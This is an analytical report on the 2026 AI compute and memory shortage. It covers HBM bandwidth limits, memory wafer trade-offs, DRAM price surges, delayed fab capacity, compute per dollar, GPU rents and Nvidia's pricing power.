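AI chips need fast memory because a fast processor is useless while it waits for data. To write each word or part of a word, a large language model generally has to fetch its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Suppose the parameters take up 200 gigabytes and the accelerator has eight HBM4 stacks. Micron lists a speed of more than 2.8 terabytes a second per stack. At 2.8 terabytes a second, eight stacks take about nine thousandths of a second to deliver all the parameters once, which limits a single user to about 110 words or parts of words a second, however fast the processor is. Operators partly get around this limit by serving many users each time they fetch the parameters.

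The speed gap between processors and memory is widening. Micron's speaker said the computing speed of AI accelerators grows about threefold every two years, while the speed of high-bandwidth memory roughly doubles at best. If both trends lasted six years, processors would be about 27 times as fast and memory at most about eight times as fast. Denser or cheaper logic transistors would then help less and less with work that depends on moving data.

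In Micron's example of two large GPU dies with eight 12-layer memory stacks, the memory has about eight times as much silicon as the GPUs. Fireside Alpha, a newsletter that covered the same talk, reports that the speaker warned that one bad DRAM die can threaten the entire system. If each of the example's 96 DRAM dies had a 99.9 percent chance of surviving assembly, about 91 percent of packages would have no failed memory die. At 99 percent, only 38 percent would. Manufacturers test the stacks before attaching them, but if a fault appears later, they can lose the GPUs as well.

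HBM also uses about three times as much silicon as DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, for the same capacity, according to Micron, which calls this a "3-to-1 trade ratio". The company attributes the difference to HBM's design, its packaging and the difficulty of manufacturing it.

If memory makers producing 100 units of DDR5 move 10 percent of their DRAM wafers to HBM, those wafers produce 3.3 units of HBM instead of 10 units of DDR5. Total output falls by about 6.7 percent, to 93.3 units, and the supply of ordinary DRAM falls by 10 percent. In practice, the loss can appear as slower growth. Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments to rise by around 20 percent in 2026 and still fall well short of demand.

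The ratio is also rising. Micron said in December 2025 that it would increase with future generations of HBM, and S&P Global (2026) reported in June that it already exceeded three to one. At four to one, the same 10 percent of wafers would produce 2.5 units of HBM instead of 3.3, so memory makers would need a third more wafers to make the same amount. If the cost of processing a wafer stayed the same, the silicon in each gigabyte of HBM would also cost a third more.

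All of these figures come from Micron, since S&P Global was also reporting remarks by a Micron executive. Micron benefits when investors and customers believe memory will stay scarce. The general claim is still plausible, because the vertical connections take up space on every die and each stack can fail in more ways than a single chip. But the ratio compares wafers rather than dollars, and it leaves out part of the cost of stacking and testing.

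Higher memory prices do not necessarily mean that memory costs more to make. In December 2025, Micron told investors to expect higher prices and lower costs in the same quarter.

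## What the market shows about the supply and price of AI compute

In his 2024 lecture, Miller said that GPUs and high-bandwidth memory had been in "extraordinary shortage" until very recently. His examples suggest that the shortage had not ended. A few months earlier, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had apologised for slowing some ChatGPT services because he couldn't get enough GPUs. Elon Musk had spent a year trying to buy more than 100,000 GPUs for a data centre in Memphis.

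In a talk to RIETI, a Japanese research institute, on 2 April 2026, Miller said that even the most influential technology companies were short of computing power. He said demand for advanced logic chips had grown much faster than the industry had expected several years earlier, and that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines already faced possible shortages (summarised in RIETI's *AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

The same year, he told the Brazilian business site NeoFeed that the scale of investment in AI over the previous two years had surprised him. He expected physical bottlenecks to continue as long as demand for powerful AI chips lasted, because even the leading companies struggled to get enough materials and energy. He also said that Taiwan's AI chip production that year would be 30 times China's, but gave no source for the figure and didn't say whether he was counting chips or computing power. In *The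 chip war's next battleground* (The Straits Times, 22 November 2026), he wrote that AI supply chains looked set to become the main area of competition between the United States and China.

Regan reports that Miller, speaking at Carnegie Mellon in February 2026, stressed "supply elasticity", which is how much producers can increase output when prices rise. Miller argued that depending on foreign suppliers is less of a worry when production can easily expand. In 2026 chipmakers could not expand production quickly, so memory prices rose steeply.

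### The memory shortage of 2026

Most of the available price figures come from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025, and its forecast that they would rise by about another 270 percent in 2026. Together these increases would make server DRAM about six times as expensive as in mid-2025. 龙's *“AI存储税”！Trendforce称：2027年，存储将占主要云厂资本开支的68%*, a fuller Chinese account of the same research, adds that the price of HBM could rise a further 70 to 140 percent in 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the situation "a 100-year flood on the memory pricing" on an earnings call on 30 July.

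A modest shortage of memory can raise its price sixfold. Suppose buyers want 20 percent more memory than is available, and a 10 percent price rise deters only about 1 percent of purchases. The price then has to rise about sixfold before demand falls to match supply. Price rises do little to deter AI companies, because their expensive processors are useless without memory.

In May, TrendForce (2026) forecast that DRAM sales would rise 303 percent in 2026 to $618.7 billion, which implies sales of about $154 billion in 2025. According to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), sales exceeded $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Micron had expected the industry to ship only around 20 percent more DRAM in 2026, so nearly all of the growth came from higher prices.

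Large customers bought memory in advance. EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* describes cloud companies securing supply through long-term agreements in the spring. Wallstreetcn, the site that published 龙's article, reported on 4 August that the three big memory makers had already sold out their 2027 capacity. Some of the long-term agreements cap the price, and by the fourth quarter these caps covered nearly half of the DRAM customers bought.

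Makers of ordinary electronics were the first to run short of memory. In January, TrendForce reported that most phone and PC brands could secure only 50 to 70 percent of the memory they had planned to buy for the year. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that DRAM makes up as much as 30 percent of the input costs of phones and laptops, and that Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15 to 20 percent. Carmakers can't easily switch suppliers because they need a long time to approve a new part. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* projects that data centres will take roughly 70 percent of the world's memory output in 2026.

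Price rises have since slowed. TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) reported that TrendForce expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise 58 to 63 percent in the second quarter of 2026 but only 13 to 18 percent in the third. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of 10 to 15 percent for the fourth quarter, falling to between zero and 5 percent by the second half of 2027. Together, the quarterly forecasts for 2027 would still raise prices by 8 to 31 percent over the year.

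Slower price growth doesn't mean that supply has recovered. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. But TrendForce found in December that shipments were still growing as the makers added capacity and moved to denser processes. Both could be right if the makers cut deliveries to buyers without long-term contracts, but a fall of that size in total output is hard to believe while every maker can sell all it produces.

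### Why new capacity comes late

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, traces the shortage to investment decisions made years earlier. TSMC and the major memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although demand for AI chips was already soaring. The memory makers were losing money at the time. A new TSMC fab takes two to four years to build, so the company could only use its existing lines more heavily. Its 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and at around 100 percent or more by the end of the year.

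More money could not buy much extra memory in 2026 either. I-Connect007's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* explains that DRAM makers had little clean-room space left for new machines, and that Micron's new fab in Idaho would not open before 2027. TrendForce expects new fabs to start adding output in the second half of 2027 and the combined supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27 percent that year. The head of Intel saw no relief until 2028. The head of SK Hynix said the shortage could last until 2030, though SK Hynix sells memory and profits when buyers expect a long shortage.

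The makers have reason to be careful. Idle fabs are costly, and CNAS recounts that repeated gluts have bankrupted one memory maker after another since the 1990s. Shortages also make demand look larger than it is. After the pandemic, customers placed the same order with several suppliers to be sure of getting chips, and chipmakers who built for those orders ended up with idle capacity.

The same could happen again. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) discusses the risk of future overcapacity, and CSIS reports that Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new South Korean plants. High memory prices were already reducing demand for phones, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. If AI companies cut their orders just as the new fabs open, memory prices could fall as steeply as they rose.

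Chinese producers could add supply sooner, and Apple has asked to use Chinese memory in some of its products. But in the Financial Times, around the beginning of August 2026, Miller argued against letting CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, sell chips to American firms. A ban does the most harm during a shortage like this one, because it keeps American buyers dependent on the three makers that are already short of capacity.

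### How much compute the money buys

The supply of AI compute still grew quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates from data up to mid-2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, but a slower rate can still add more computing power. For example, if sales grow sixfold from 1 to 6, they rise by 5, and if they then grow 2.5-fold from 6 to 15, they rise by 9.

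Spending grew more slowly than that. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) gives plans for 2026 that add up to about $740 billion, or 1.8 times as much. If spending on chips grew at the same rate, 2.5 times the compute for 1.8 times the money means about 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, which is about the yearly growth that a doubling every two years requires.

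The close match is partly luck. Capital spending pays for buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Epoch AI counts chips sold to buyers worldwide, while the spending figures cover four American companies. The figures also cover different periods, and companies don't always spend what they plan.

Small changes in the assumptions change the result considerably. If chips rose from 50 to 60 percent of capital spending, spending on chips grew about 2.2-fold and compute per dollar only 1.2-fold. If compute instead grew threefold a year, closer to CNAS's estimate, compute per dollar rose 1.7-fold. Compute per dollar rose in each of these cases, but the figures are too rough to show whether it rose at the traditional pace of Moore's Law.

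A more direct measure gives a similar result. In 2024, Epoch AI compared the performance of AI hardware with its price at release and found that performance per dollar improved by around 30 percent a year, doubling every two and a half years or slightly longer. But release prices don't reflect what buyers pay during a shortage.

None of this shows that transistors got cheaper, since better designs, faster memory and shorter numbers that need less arithmetic also raise AI performance. Epoch AI's November 2026 article *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* estimates how much work the world's AI chips could do running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, much faster than the computing power of the chips sold, largely because newer chips suit this work better. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

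Memory prices could reverse the gain in 2027. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98 percent in 2026 and 50 percent in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47 percent in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027. If these companies spent 100 in 2025, they would spend 198 in 2026, with 93 going to memory, and 297 in 2027, with 202 going to memory. Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall from 105 to 95.

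The 68 percent is probably too high, because all other spending seems unlikely to fall while so many data centres are under construction. But the direction is plausible, since cloud companies would be spending 50 percent more in a year when the supply of server memory grows by only 27 percent. Compute per dollar could then fall unless designers manage with less memory in each system, which TrendForce expects some to try.

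### Rents for older chips

High total spending doesn't show that compute has become more expensive. A company that pays 1.8 times as much for 2.5 times the compute pays 28 percent less per unit. The rental price of a single type of chip is a better guide to scarcity than total spending, because the chip stays the same from year to year.

Using data from two market analysts, CNAS found that renting Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2023, cost more per hour in spring 2026 than several years earlier. Normally an old chip gets cheaper to rent as newer chips do the same work for less. If each year's new chips offered 1.4 times as much compute per dollar as the previous year's, the rent for an H100 should fall to a little over a third of its starting level in three years. If new chips stopped improving, it should stay about level.

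So even a complete end to Moore's Law could not by itself explain why the rent went up. More expensive electricity might explain a little of the rise, but CNAS attributes the rise to demand, and the other evidence supports this. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what the company could produce.

Prices show only part of the scarcity because, according to CNAS, TSMC keeps capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when others would pay more. Google reportedly could not meet its 2026 production targets for AI chips because it had not reserved enough manufacturing capacity. AI companies also respond to some of the scarcity by limiting usage instead of raising prices.

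Slower scaling contributes to the shortage indirectly. CNAS notes that improvements in memory density have stalled over the past decade. If the number of bits on a wafer doubled every two years, existing fabs could supply about 41 percent more memory each year without processing more wafers. Without density gains, all growth has to come from additional wafers, and once existing fabs are full, new ones take years to build. Supply therefore responds less to a jump in demand, so prices rise further and stay high for longer. This is the best support in the 2026 market for Miller's warning that free gains in computing could end.

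### Nvidia's pricing power

Nvidia's profits are another possible explanation for why compute is expensive. In his 2024 lecture, Miller cited an estimate that 90 percent of advanced AI systems were trained on Nvidia's chips. He said Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft were designing their own accelerators partly because they didn't want to pay Nvidia's prices.

Nvidia's annual accounts show how far its prices exceed production costs. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from 65 percent in the year to January 2022 to 75 percent in the year to January 2025. An accelerator that costs $10,000 to make would sell for about $28,600 at a 65 percent margin and $40,000 at 75 percent, a 40 percent price increase with no change in manufacturing cost.

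The comparison exaggerates the price rise for any one product, because over those years Nvidia went from selling mainly graphics cards for games to selling mainly data-centre chips, which have higher margins. Nvidia also has to pay for research and software out of its margin. Still, the comparison shows how little of the price depends on transistors. If the accelerator's $10,000 manufacturing cost rose by 20 percent and Nvidia added only the extra $2,000 to its price, buyers would pay 5 percent more.

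Market power alone doesn't explain the shortage, though. A monopolist keeps prices high by producing less than it could, but Nvidia reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity in this period and TSMC turned it down. Fortune (30 May 2026) also names excess demand as the main reason for rising chip costs. Nvidia's strong position lets it charge as much as buyers will pay in a shortage. Competition from its customers' own chips cannot lower prices much while those chips need the same scarce wafers and memory.

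Memory makers are taking a growing share of spending on AI compute. TrendForce estimates that HBM4 memory will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes. CSIS expects that one of Nvidia's next processors could carry 384 gigabytes, which would cost about $9,200 to $16,900 at those prices. That is roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the current price of a Blackwell GPU, assuming the GPU costs as much as a Tesla Model 3, or about $40,000.

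TrendForce expects Nvidia to cite the cost of memory to justify raising its own prices. To keep a 75 percent margin, Nvidia would have to charge $4 more for every extra dollar it paid for memory. If scarcity raised the cost of an accelerator's memory by $5,000, buyers would pay $20,000 more for the accelerator, including $15,000 for Nvidia's margin.

### Who can afford frontier AI

Miller told NeoFeed that not every country would have trillions of dollars for AI infrastructure or for training leading models. He was not very worried, because many open models are available, some free, and he expected most of the economic value to come from applications rather than chips. He thought the harder task for a country like Brazil would be changing how companies and governments work so that they benefit from AI.

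However, a university that downloads a free, open model still has to buy or rent accelerators to run it, in the same market as Microsoft. CSIS warns that smaller companies, universities and even governments are less able to absorb the higher prices. CNAS compares the $30 million that Congress approved for a national programme of computing for researchers with the roughly $690 billion that the largest companies were expected to invest in 2026, which is about 23,000 times as much.

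Whether the largest companies can keep paying depends on what they earn from AI. Asked in April 2026 if the investment was a bubble, Miller said some of it was clearly speculative, but leading AI companies already made profit margins of around 30 to 40 percent on inference (running finished models for customers). He treated the cost of training new models separately. At a 35 percent margin, a company with $30 billion in inference revenue has $10.5 billion left for training and research, and it needs investors to cover any spending beyond that.
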